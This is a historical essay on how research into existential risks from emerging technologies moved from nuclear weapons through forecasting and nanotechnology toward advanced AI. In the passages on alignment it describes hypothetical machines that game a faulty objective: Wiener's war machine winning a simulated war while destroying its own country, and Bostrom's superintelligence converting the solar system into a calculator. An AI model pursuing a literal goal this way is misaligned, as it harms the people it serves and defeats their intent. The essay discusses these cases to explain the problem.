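# Research on the long-term impacts of emerging technologies, and how it came to focus on advanced AI

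## What this research studies and the terms it uses

Research on the long-term impacts of emerging technologies studies how inventions still in development could change human life over decades, centuries or longer, and especially whether any of them could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Philosophers, physicists, engineers, computer scientists and economists have worked on it, mostly in small groups. The first major worry was nuclear weapons. Worries about nanotechnology, the enhancement of human abilities, engineered diseases and artificial intelligence (AI) came later, and many researchers now regard advanced AI as the greatest danger.

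The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford went through much of this change in ten years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, and it announced on its first website that it would study how expected technologies "may change human beings and transform the human condition". Its first major project, funded by the European Union, ran from 2006 to 2008 and dealt with the ethics of human enhancement. Anders Sandberg, one of the institute's earliest researchers, recalls in its final report that the Oxford team took the part on improving mental abilities (Sandberg (2024), *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*). By late 2015, the University of Oxford's *Spreading the word about 'existential threat'* described the institute as the world's largest research institute working on the prospect of smarter-than-human AI. That year, a picture caption in The New Yorker's *The Doomsday Invention*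 (2015) introduced Bostrom as a philosopher focused on AI risks.

This report asks why research on emerging technologies in general came to concentrate on AI. Progress in AI could explain it, but so could money or the interests of a few influential people. In 2002, Bostrom's *Existential Risks* had already listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, but placed it below the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology and below nuclear war in a rough order of likelihood. Since AI was already on that list, the report has to explain why researchers later gave it more weight.

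### Technologies that have not yet had their effect

An emerging technology is one still in development whose main effects on society have yet to appear. Scholars have not agreed on a much more exact definition. In *What Is an Emerging Technology?*, Rotolo, Hicks and Martin (2015) narrowed 2,201 publications with the term or a close variant in their titles to twelve studies that helped to define it. Only two of the twelve explicitly included radical novelty. The paper's own definition has five parts: radical novelty, relatively fast growth, some coherence over time, the potential for a prominent impact, and uncertainty. The uncertainty arises because the largest impact is still to come and nobody can measure it yet.

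Rotolo and colleagues use radio to show how far a technology can move from its original purpose. Wireless equipment began as laboratory apparatus for measuring electromagnetic waves. It was later used to communicate with lighthouses that telegraph wires could not reach, and then to carry voices and broadcasts. An observer in the laboratory would have had little reason to ask how broadcasting might affect politics. Rotolo and colleagues also warn that labels such as "nanotechnology" group together things that might be better kept apart. The label "AI" has the same problem, since it covers chess programs and face recognition as well as machines that nobody has built.

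### Global catastrophes and existential ones

Bostrom's 2002 paper sorts risks by scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group at risk: one person, a local population, or all of humankind. Intensity is endurable if the victims can recover or cope, and terminal if they die or permanently lose the kind of life they hoped to live. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. An existential risk is global and terminal. Its bad outcome would either destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

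That last clause also covers disasters that leave survivors. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) explains that, on this view, a collapse from which people never recovered culturally, economically or technologically might be almost as bad as extinction.

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a global scale, whether or not humanity could recover. The minimum level of harm is vague. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, offered a rough threshold, which Baum (2009) reports in his review of the book as 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. The survey article *Extinction of the human species* still finds no single precise definition.

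Two of Bostrom's examples show that a global catastrophe need not be existential. One is a world war fought with conventional weapons. The Second World War killed several times the threshold of ten million people, and humanity recovered. The other is a limited nuclear exchange, say between India and Pakistan. It could destroy whole cities, but Bostrom judged that it would not permanently thwart humankind's potential. His judgment about conventional war is better supported, because the world has recovered from such a war and no one has seen it recover from a nuclear exchange.

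Some other definitions are narrower than Bostrom's. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, in wording that Congress enacted in 2022, defines an existential risk as only the potential for human extinction. A permanent collapse that left a few million people alive would count as existential under Bostrom's definition but only as globally catastrophic under U.S. law. The Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk has also used the narrower sense, as the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies noted in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*. Beard and Torres call Bostrom's definition perhaps the most canonical, and most of the arguments in this history depend on its wider sense.

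*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects to the scheme on moral grounds, arguing that it moves mass violence on a planetary scale into a less risky category and that genocide by definition falls outside the existential one. Bostrom had already written that "endurable" does not mean acceptable or not very serious. This answers the charge of indifference but leaves open how much attention and money endurable disasters should get once they are ranked below existential ones.

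Whether something counts as a "risk" in Bostrom's sense depends on what people know at the time, since they can only act on what they know. For example, before the first atomic test, some physicists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. It could not have done so, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because there was some chance of disaster given what people knew then.

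### The vocabulary of AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Definitions vary, and people who disagree about whether a system qualifies often have different definitions in mind. A single system that could draft a contract, audit a company's books and design a laboratory experiment to a professional standard would be a candidate, but a chess engine that beats every grandmaster is not AGI, because it can only play chess. Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, including mathematics, military strategy and diplomacy.

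Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. In Bostrom's 2002 example, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. The machine does exactly what it was told, but the goal is faulty because it leaves out everything else people care about.

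AI governance is the study and practice of the rules, institutions and agreements that steer AI development. The Future of Humanity Institute lists a 2021 study by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe among its key papers on the subject. Zaidi and Dafoe examined the Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, for lessons about controlling powerful technologies in general.

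AI safety is the most disputed of these terms. Broadly, it means research on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, such as testing whether a chatbot will explain how to make a dangerous chemical. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find that many researchers would accept this broad definition but often speak and act as though the field concerned catastrophes from future systems. Work on biased algorithms, privacy or misinformation then counts as marginal or as outside the field. The two philosophers argue for the broad definition, partly because a field's boundaries affect who gets funding and whom politicians treat as experts. Their argument is about what the term should mean, but the narrower usage more accurately describes the groups in this history, which worked mainly on advanced systems and very large harms.

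### Three outlooks behind the work

Many of the researchers already had a view about what the future should be like, or what people owe to it, when they came to the subject. One such view is transhumanism, which holds that people should use technology to overcome human biological limits, for instance by editing genes to slow ageing. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, according to the journalist Tom Ough's book chapter *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), which draws on interviews with many of the people involved. People who are enthusiastic about such technologies also have reason to study their dangers, because gene editing that might reverse ageing might also help someone build a more harmful virus.

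Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Toby Ord, an early recruit to the Oxford institute, compared how much charities achieved with the same amount of money and concluded that the best ones fought neglected diseases in poor countries. In 2009 he and William MacAskill, then a graduate student, started a charity whose members give away a tenth of their earnings.

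Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. According to Beard and Torres, the astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that some 500 trillion people could yet live if humanity survived on Earth for another ten million years. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would then be worth 500 million lives in expectation. Bostrom claimed in a 2013 article that, under many theories of value, even relatively small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value.

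The calculation assumes that it is a loss when people who might have existed never do. The philosopher Jan Narveson denied this. He was in favour of making people happy but "neutral about making happy people". The calculation also assumes that someone knows a particular grant or policy lowers the risk by a millionth and does not raise it by as much.

These outlooks overlap, but a person can hold one without holding the others. For example, someone can fear engineered pandemics out of concern for people alive today and have no interest in living for a thousand years.

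### Why the subject is hard to study

Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents by counting past accidents, but no one can estimate the risk of human extinction this way. Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that societies learned to handle fires, epidemics and industrial accidents by trial and error, which cannot work for a disaster that leaves nobody to learn from it. Humanity's survival so far is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because people can only look back from a world in which people survived. Researchers call this kind of distortion an observation selection effect.

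The technology often does not exist yet. In the same paper, Bostrom described self-replicating machines the size of bacteria that could eat up the biosphere, and he argued that a defence would be considerably harder to develop than the weapon. Nobody could test that claim because nobody had built either one. Researchers in this position work from physical theory, analogies with older weapons, models and expert opinion, and they can easily mistake a vivid scenario for a likely one. Bostrom has called one form of this error "good-story bias", the habit of dismissing a scenario because it would make a dull film.

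Long-term forecasts are hard to check even when they are expressed as numbers. In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees put the chance of civilisation surviving the next hundred years at perhaps 50 per cent. Beard and Torres think the figure has little scientific value, although it drew public and scholarly attention to the subject. No one will be able to check it for a long time, and even then the outcome of a single century could not show whether 50 per cent was a better estimate than 80.

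Market forecasters try to predict what will sell, to whom and by when. Their task is easier than studying long-term impacts because they can check their predictions against sales figures within a few years. One of the definitions that Rotolo and colleagues collected takes a similar approach, calling technologies emerging if they could have much greater economic influence within about fifteen years. Researchers who study long-term impacts often cannot give a date, and they devote much of their attention to outcomes they consider improbable. The same institutions have sometimes done both kinds of work. For example, an Oxford programme on future technology that employed a key member of Bostrom's team also produced the much-repeated claim that automation might threaten 47 per cent of jobs. Sandberg remarks that people widely misunderstood this claim.

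Researchers who study harms that are already occurring can interview victims and examine the systems involved. They can compare a face classifier's error rates across groups of people, publish the result and check whether the next version does better. Harding and Kirk-Giannini regard this work as continuous with research on future catastrophes. The two have grown closer in one respect, because researchers now test existing models for dangerous capabilities and for early signs of behaviour that would matter more in stronger models. But they still need an argument to connect the results of these tests to future models, and most of the disagreement is about that argument.

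### The evidence for the history

Participants wrote much of the available material on this history. Sandberg calls his report an epitaph for the institute, which closed in 2024, and warns that it will "not be unbiased, nor complete". Memoirs of this kind are good on motives and informal conversations but weaker on quarrels. Sandberg says the bureaucracy of Oxford's philosophy faculty slowly suffocated the institute, though he concedes that the institute had neglected university politics. The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate* also attributes the closure to bureaucratic hurdles, but it relies on Sandberg's report and so is not independent evidence.

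Histories of the whole field have a subtler bias, which comes from where they begin. Beard and Torres, who are part of the field, date existential risk studies as a unified field to Bostrom's 2002 paper and treat the atomic scientists of the 1940s as part of its prehistory. This starts the field's history with Bostrom, a transhumanist philosopher. If the history started with the physicists, the field would look more like a branch of arms control that later changed its subject.

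Outside interviewers can ask questions that participants would not ask themselves, but they depend on who agrees to talk and what those people remember. For example, the story of the institute's founding is that Bostrom charmed the entrepreneur James Martin over dinner at Oxford, and Martin then provided money. Ough warns that only a second-hand anecdote remains, because Bostrom no longer recalls which dinner happened when and Martin died in 2013. Bostrom now hosts Ough's chapter on his own website, which suggests that he finds its portrayal of him acceptable.

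Grant records are more reliable for dates and sums, but they show what a funder awarded, not always how it was spent. In 2018 the foundation Open Philanthropy granted the institute £13.3 million, and Sandberg says much of it went unspent because the faculty restricted hiring. Grant records can also give a misleading picture of a recipient's interests. The insurer Amlin supplied about a fifth of the institute's funding up to 2016, for work on flawed risk models in insurance, a subject Sandberg describes as not a natural fit.

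Later memory can't change published papers, but it can affect which ones people select for a list. The list of key papers that the Future of Humanity Institute left on its website has seventeen entries under AI safety and AI governance and five under human enhancement. One of those five is a paper on the motives of advanced AI that also appears under AI safety. A reader would probably not guess the institute's first major project from this list.

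The early papers are also a biased record of the researchers' interests, because funding influenced their topics. Sandberg recalls that staff sometimes wrote on less relevant topics to pay the bills, and that they used the enhancement project partly to protect work on the questions that really interested them. If he is right, the early publications overstate how much the institute cared about enhancement, and the later turn to AI came partly from a change in what its researchers had the funding to write about. He wrote this in 2024, when the institute had long been famous for its work on AI, so hindsight may have affected his memory. Bostrom's 2002 paper gives his account some support, since it shows that the founder already counted AI among the dangers three years before the institute opened.

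## 1945 to 1985: Nuclear fear, technology forecasting and early warnings about machines

Alan Turing warned in 1951 that thinking machines would at some stage take control, half a century before Bostrom included a badly programmed superintelligence in his list of ways humanity might end. No institute or research programme followed Turing's warning. But scientists in this period did organise against dangers they had helped create, beginning with the atomic bomb, and governments paid analysts to forecast technology decades ahead. The forecasters also asked a panel of experts a question about machine intelligence.

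### Scientists who warned about their own work

In June 1945, Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago wrote the Franck report, in which they opposed a surprise nuclear attack on Japan and predicted a costly arms race. Members of the same circle started the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, whose first issue came out four months after Hiroshima, and helped set up the Federation of Atomic Scientists (Beard and Bronson, *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, 2023). The Federation worked in Washington to influence officials, while the Bulletin stayed in Chicago and addressed the public, because its founders thought public pressure was the key to responsible politics.

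The artist Martyl Langsdorf, who was married to a Manhattan Project scientist, drew the Doomsday Clock for the magazine's cover in 1947. She set it at seven minutes to midnight, and the editor moved it to three minutes when the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949. It stood at two minutes in 1953, after the United States and the Soviet Union had both tested hydrogen bombs, and at seventeen in 1991. These settings are editorial judgements that can't be converted into probabilities, so the Clock has been good for publicity but of little use for comparing nuclear war with other dangers.

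By 1955 the fear of ruined cities had grown into a fear of human extinction. In the Russell-Einstein manifesto, Albert Einstein, the philosopher Bertrand Russell and other prominent scientists warned that a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race", mostly through slow sickness from radioactive fallout. Two years later Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat started the Pugwash conferences, named after the Nova Scotia village where the industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for the first meeting. The conferences gave Soviet and Western scientists a way to talk, and Beard and Bronson credit them with vital groundwork for the test ban treaty of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972.

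It is hard to say how much the scientists and protesters limited the spread of nuclear weapons. President Kennedy predicted that perhaps 25 countries would have them by the end of the 1970s, and only ten have ever built them. Beard and Bronson give the scientists and protesters some of the credit, though Bronson was running the Bulletin when their chapter appeared. Comparing Kennedy's prediction with the outcome also doesn't separate the scientists' influence from that of military alliances, which gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less reason to build a bomb.

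In December 1983 the atmospheric scientist Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published the theory of nuclear winter, which held that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and cool the land below. In their model, many exchanges of several thousand megatons cooled land to between −15 and −25 °C. But the model treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column, with no oceans to supply heat. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported in 1986 that three-dimensional models showed much milder cooling. They judged the apocalyptic version very improbable but still expected serious harm to food supplies. Sagan had described the theory in a mass-circulation magazine before the paper came out. Later researchers on extreme risks have faced the same choice between warning early and waiting for better models.

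In the 1970s, biologists paused some experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from different organisms, until they had agreed on safety rules. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment. In 1974 he and ten others publicly called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments. About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the halt with graded rules. Riskier experiments needed stricter laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the most dangerous experiments had to wait. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years, as the feared accidents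 did not happen.

Asilomar became the standard example of scientists governing themselves, and the organisers of a 2017 conference on AI met at the same site. But the conditions were favourable, because the field was small, many of its laboratories depended on the same public funder, and the organisers had kept biological weapons off the agenda. The good safety record could be due to the precautions, or the danger may never have been large.

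### Scenarios and the Delphi method

The RAND Corporation began in 1946 as a research project for the US Army Air Forces. Its staff advised on weapons that would take years to build and on a kind of war that nobody had fought. To help with this work, the physicist Herman Kahn wrote scenarios, step-by-step accounts of how a crisis might unfold and where a decision could change its course. His book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) included a table of possible outcomes for the United States, ranging from 2 million dead and one year of economic recovery to 160 million dead and 100 years of recovery. He wanted planners to see that these outcomes differed and that policy could affect which one occurred. The mathematician James Newman called the book a moral tract on mass murder. Bostrom's distinction between endurable and terminal disasters later drew a similar complaint.

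Scenarios can also mislead because detail makes a story more believable, even though a sequence of events can't be more probable than any one of its steps. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. Some judged the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Others judged the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a break. The second group gave the higher probability, although the two events together can't be more likely than the break alone.

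The Delphi method relies on a panel of experts who never meet. They answer a series of questionnaires anonymously, so that nobody defers to a famous name or defends an opinion just because they have already voiced it. The method originated at RAND in the late 1940s, and Daye (2018) shows that its designs kept changing over the next two decades.

The best-known early application is the study that Gordon and Helmer (1964) describe in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half were RAND staff or consultants, and the outsiders included the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. There were six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each went through four rounds about two months apart. The science panel's rounds went like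 this:

1. Members listed inventions and discoveries that they thought the world urgently needed and could achieve within fifty years. The researchers merged the answers into 49 items.
2. For each item, members spread 100 percentage points over a series of periods, the last of them after 2013. The researchers worked out the year by which each member gave the item an even chance, and then the panel's median and quartiles. (The quartiles enclose the middle half of the answers.)
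3. The researchers announced a consensus on ten items and invited objections. They chose 17 of the other 39 to pursue, reworded some, and asked members with unusually early or late dates for their reasons.
4. Members read the majority's date and the minority's reasons, and then gave final dates.

A panel's forecasts could change greatly in this process. The science panel's median date for the widespread use of drugs to change personality went from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983. The researchers had reworded the item along the way, so nobody can tell how much of the shift came from panelists changing their minds.

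The researchers changed the question on machine intelligence even more. The automation panel first considered computers becoming "the most significant intelligence on earth". In the next round, the researchers asked about a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150. They later explained that "comprehends" meant only that it could respond to printed questions. The panel's median forecast was 1995 in that round and 1990 in the last. The new question was much clearer and easier to date, but it left out what might happen to people if they were no longer the most intelligent beings.

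| Forecast in 1964 | Date or figure | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A machine scores above 150 on standard IQ tests | Median 1990, quartiles 1984 and 2000 | No machine came close by 2000. Systems that could answer such a wide range of printed questions arrived in the 2020s |
| World population in 2000 | 5.1 billion | About 6.1 billion |
| A permanent base on the Moon | By 1984 | None so far |
| Shops link directly to banks to check credit and record sales | Median between 1974 and 1979 | Roughly right. Card terminals began to spread around 1980 |

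The panel on automation predicted machine intelligence about thirty years too early, and its range of dates was too narrow. Gordon and Helmer found that, on average, the gap between the quartiles was about as long as the time until the median date, and the median fell a third of the way through that gap. If a panel expected something in *x* years, half the answers therefore fell between about 2*x*/3 and 5*x*/3 years ahead. For the IQ machine *x* was 26, which gives a range from 1981 to 2007, wider than the panel's own but still too early.

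When the researchers repeated a question, the gap between the quartiles typically shrank to about five-eighths of its original size. Participants may have persuaded one another, but the panels' membership also changed between questionnaires. On the automation panel, 42 per cent of participants answered only one questionnaire and 15 per cent answered all four. Agreement among experts is also weak evidence of accuracy, as the IQ forecast shows. Gordon and Helmer acknowledged most of these problems, and admitted that many questions were ambiguous and that they should have pressed harder for the reasons behind minority opinions.

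One panellist objected that publishing a forecast might change the event itself. Gordon and Helmer replied that if announcing a probability *x* changes the true probability to *f*(*x*), the forecaster can still be right by announcing a value for which *f*(*x*) = *x*. There is always at least one such value if *f* has no jumps. An accurate public forecast is therefore logically possible, but this does not help much in practice because nobody knows *f*.

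The Delphi method spread anyway. RAND counted hundreds of published Delphi studies in a later critique of the method, and Olaf Helmer co-founded the Institute for the Future in 1968, according to the institute's *Our Future History*. Surveys of AI experts since 2008 have asked the same kind of question, usually without the rounds of feedback.

### The Limits to Growth

Delphi panels could estimate when an invention would arrive, but they were poor at predicting how several trends would affect one another. The Club of Rome, a private group of businessmen, officials and scientists, commissioned a computer model to work out these interactions. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published the results as *The Limits to Growth* in 1972.

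Much of the book's case rests on the arithmetic of growth. If a resource would last *s* years at today's rate of use, and use grows by a fraction *r* each year, it will last only ln(*rs* + 1)/*r* years. The book gives the example of chromium, whose known reserves would have lasted 420 years at a constant rate of use, but 95 years if use grew by 2.6 per cent a year. At the same growth rate, five times the reserves would have lasted 154 years.

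The model, called World3, simulated population, industrial capital, food, pollution and non-renewable resources from 1900 to 2100. At each step it used the current totals to calculate changes such as births, deaths and investment, then updated the totals. The modellers had to supply a rule for every link between these quantities, such as how fast the cost of mining rises as deposits run down. In the standard run, rising mining costs take capital away from industry until new investment can't replace worn-out machinery. Industrial output falls, then food production, which depends on fertiliser and fuel, and finally population. When the modellers doubled the initial resources, pollution caused the collapse instead.

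The main criticism came from researchers at the University of Sussex, who argued in *Models of Doom* (1973) that the pessimism came from the assumptions. One of them, Christopher Freeman, called the model "Malthus with a computer". The model let growth compound every year but mostly treated technical progress as a one-time improvement. When the Sussex group let resource discovery, recycling and pollution control improve steadily too, they could postpone the collapse indefinitely. The Meadows team replied that the critics had assumed such progress would continue forever, arrive in time and cost little. They also said their runs showed how a growing system tends to behave when it responds late to its limits, and were never meant as predictions.

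I think the Sussex group was right that the choice of assumptions determines the result, a point largely conceded in the reply. Later data have not settled the matter. In 2008 the physicist Graham Turner found that thirty years of figures had stayed close to the standard run, but that run still shows growth in those years, so the match does not test whether collapse follows.

### Congress's own forecasters

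Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely effects, usually for a legislature or government. The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 because members had to vote on technologies they could otherwise learn about mainly from the agencies and companies promoting them. Congressional committees requested studies, and a board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats decided whether to approve them. Staff worked on each study with a panel of outside experts and interested parties, then set out policy options without recommending one. The office published about 750 reports this way.

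Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Republicans had won both houses the previous November and had promised to cut the cost of Congress. The office cost a little over $20 million a year, and opponents argued that other bodies could do its work and that its reports often arrived too late to affect a vote. Some observers think Republicans also resented its sceptical studies of President Reagan's missile defence programme. The budget argument is well documented, but observers infer the resentment mostly from who voted to close the office.

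The office's studies of automation dealt mainly with jobs and training, as in its 1984 report on computerised manufacturing. The RAND panel's concerns had been similar. A third of its members expected social upheaval from automation, and Gordon and Helmer's list of future dangers included mass unemployment, war, unequal distribution of resources and the misuse of genetics, but not loss of control over machines.

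### Turing, Wiener and Good

A few people did warn of that loss. Turing expected that machines that could learn would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". Muehlhauser (2012) quotes the passage in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas on the subject. Turing did not explain how machines would take over or what anyone should do about it. The idea already existed in fiction. Beard and Bronson trace the thought that self-improving machines might cause human extinction to an 1863 piece by the novelist Samuel Butler.

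Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and animals), gave a more exact account in the journal *Science* in 1960. A program that learns can outplay the person who wrote it, as one draughts program already had. It may also act too fast for anyone to intervene. People who start such a machine therefore have to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Wiener imagined a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for scoring a win did not match what the country wanted, the machine might achieve a winning score while destroying the country. This is now called the alignment problem, and Bostrom's machine that turns the solar system into a calculator fails in the same way.

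Arthur Samuel, who had written the draughts program, published a refutation in *Science* a few months later. He argued that a machine has no will and that its conclusions follow only from what people put into it. This is a good answer to the fear that machines will rebel, but it misses Wiener's point, because his war machine also has no will and does exactly what its makers told it to do.

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, asked what would happen when machines could design machines. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, imagined building a machine with the potential of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby, and then, at little extra cost, a baby Newton. People would educate it, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a better machine. His more famous paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent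 Machine* (1966), which people usually cite as 1965, turns this into a short argument:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind.
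5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Step 4 is the weakest because it shows that improvement could continue, but not that it would be fast or large. If each new machine improved on its predecessor by half as much as the one before, the total gain would never exceed twice the first improvement. The argument works only if the machines get better at design faster than the remaining problems get harder. Good saw part of this difficulty in 1962, when he allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling but thought this unlikely. He guessed that such machines would arrive in 1978.

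### Why no institute followed

Some of the reasons appear in the published record. Good opened his famous paper by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so he was not urging anyone to slow down. The section on such machines and their value takes up about four of the paper's more than fifty pages, and much of the rest is about meaning, information retrieval and networks of nerve cells. In 1962 he had wanted a single machine under United Nations control, but he also joked that rival American and Soviet machines would decide to merge. He did not write until 1998 that "survival" should perhaps have been "extinction". Turing's 1951 talk was not published in his lifetime. Wiener's warning reached a wide scientific audience, but one of the leading researchers in the field rejected it in print.

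Other explanations are conjecture. Progress in AI disappointed its funders in the late 1960s and 1970s, which probably made the danger seem remote, but I know of no document in which anyone gives this as the reason for not starting an institute. A shortage of money is less convincing, because Eaton had paid for Pugwash and the Institute for the Future had found support for studying the distant future.

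A more likely reason is that scientists organised around hazards they could already identify. Physicists were responding to Hiroshima, and biologists to a planned experiment. In the early 1980s, computer scientists founded Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, whose first major concern was that faulty computers might start a nuclear war.

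## 1986 to 2000: Nanotechnology and the transhumanist mailing lists

Unlike the physicists and biologists of earlier decades, the engineer Eric Drexler wanted people to prepare for machines that nobody knew how to build. Drexler (1986), in *Engines of Creation*, described molecular machines that could make almost anything, including copies of themselves. That year he and his wife, Christine Peterson, founded the Foresight Institute to prepare people for these machines. Some of the people who took up his ideas also expected machines to become more intelligent than humans, and at first they mostly looked forward to this.

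### Assemblers

Drexler's assembler is a programmable machine about the size of a large molecule. It holds a workpiece still and brings a reactive molecule to an exact spot on it, where a bond forms. Chemists usually mix molecules in a liquid and let them collide, so they have little control over where a large molecule reacts. Drexler expected engineers to make the first assemblers from designed proteins and then use those to build tougher ones. In his most detailed example, assemblers grow a rocket engine in a vat in less than a day. They link up into a scaffold in the shape of the engine, build a lattice of diamond and sapphire inside it, and float away. The engine has less than a tenth of the mass of a metal one.

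This proposal is usually called molecular nanotechnology. Nanotechnology in the broad sense also includes carbon nanotubes and scanning tunnelling microscopes, but GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* distinguishes them from Drexler's idea because nobody can program them to manufacture large objects. Drexler claims in Times Higher Education's *You have been 'grey gooed'* that he introduced the word "nanotechnology", but the website Fourmilab notes that a 1974 Japanese paper had already used it with an entirely different meaning.

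### How to judge a machine that does not exist

Drexler thought engineers could work out what was physically possible long before they could say when it would happen. He argued that a scientist's exact general law is wrong if it is off by even a tiny amount, while an engineer only has to show that something will work well enough. Nobody needs to know the precise load on a bridge cable, or the precise load that would break it, so long as the cable is clearly strong enough. A design with wide safety margins can therefore be sound even if some of the figures behind it are rough.

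He also pointed to living cells, where ribosomes already assemble complex molecules (proteins) from coded instructions. Machines of that size can evidently work despite heat and quantum uncertainty.

Drexler used Leonardo da Vinci as a historical test. Leonardo understood geometry and leverage and lacked only good enough parts, so the ball bearings he proposed did come into use, some three hundred years later. His flying machines could never have worked as he described them, because nobody yet understood aerodynamics, but he was right that flight was possible, since birds could do it. Drexler concluded that people can trust a projection when they know the basic laws involved, and should take it seriously when a working example already exists in nature.

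This method can show whether a design breaks a known physical law, but not when it will be built or what it will cost. Drexler acknowledged this, citing the space shuttle, which was clearly possible but missed its forecasts by years and billions of dollars. He nevertheless wrote that assemblers and related machines would spread across the world within ten to fifty years. That period ends in 2036, and no one has yet built a general-purpose assembler.

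The method also has trouble with long chains of steps. The ribosome is evidence that a molecular machine can build proteins in water, but it's much weaker evidence that one can build diamond. Drexler replied that evolution works by small changes and so had no easy way to replace proteins with anything better. That explains why cells contain no assemblers, but it doesn't show that anyone can make one. An assembler of his kind might also have ten thousand moving parts, and knowing that each part has a generous margin isn't enough to predict how often the whole machine will jam. According to Fourmilab, critics found it hard to refute his claim that the machines violated no law of physics, but a design can obey the laws of physics and still not work. Chemists took up the dispute in earnest after 2000.

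The early steps he proposed have held up better. He argued that designing a protein to fold predictably should be easier than predicting how a natural protein folds, and within three years a DuPont researcher presented a protein designed from scratch.

### Grey goo

Drexler estimated that an assembler could copy itself in about 17 minutes. A fast enzyme processes almost a million molecules a second, so he assumed that an assembler's arm could place a million atoms a second. He estimated that the parts of a complete replicator, including a simple computer and a tape of instructions, would total under 150 million atoms, but assumed a billion to be safe. Placing a billion atoms at that rate would take 1,000 seconds.

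The table illustrates what happens if every copy also makes copies. After *t* seconds there are 2^(*t*/1,000) replicators. The table assumes that the average atom weighs as much as a carbon atom, which makes each replicator about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kg, and that the raw material never runs out.

| Time | Doublings | Replicators | Total mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 36 | 69 billion | About 1.4 milligrams |
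| 18.3 hours | 66 | 7 × 10¹⁹ | About 1.5 tonnes |
| 38.3 hours | 138 | 3 × 10⁴¹ | More than the Earth |

The last row is impossible. In a bottle with a kilogram of usable material, growth would stop after less than sixteen hours. But ten times as much material would keep it going for only another 55 minutes, which is why exponential growth is hard to contain once it starts.

Drexler worried about replicators that could survive in the natural environment. In a passage quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, he imagined artificial plants, with leaves no more efficient than solar cells, crowding out real plants with inedible foliage. He also imagined artificial bacteria that might spread on the wind and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. Enthusiasts already called this the grey goo problem, though Drexler pointed out that the replicators need not be grey or gooey.

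The calculation is a poor guide to how quickly this would happen. Replicators in the middle of a growing patch would run out of material, so only those at the edge could multiply, and the patch would then grow roughly with the square of time. Wind would speed this up by starting new patches. A free-living replicator would also need to find energy, get rid of heat and break down many different materials, while an assembler in a factory needs none of these abilities. Drexler suggested that a machine dependent on special prefabricated parts would be easier to control. He also worried about deliberate use, because a state with replicators could make enormous numbers of weapons. He later called grey goo an "obsolete distraction", but the scenario had given his readers a clear example of an accident that could not be allowed to happen even once.

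### What Drexler wrote about AI

The book has a chapter on thinking machines. Drexler distinguished technical AI, which would do engineering and science, from social AI, which would deal with people and might pass for human in conversation. He expected technical AI to matter more and thought it might be easier to build. His best evidence was EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that invented and tested its own rules of thumb. In 1981 Lenat used it to design a fleet for a national war-game tournament. The other players laughed at the fleet, but it beat theirs, and Lenat gave the program about 40 per cent of the credit.

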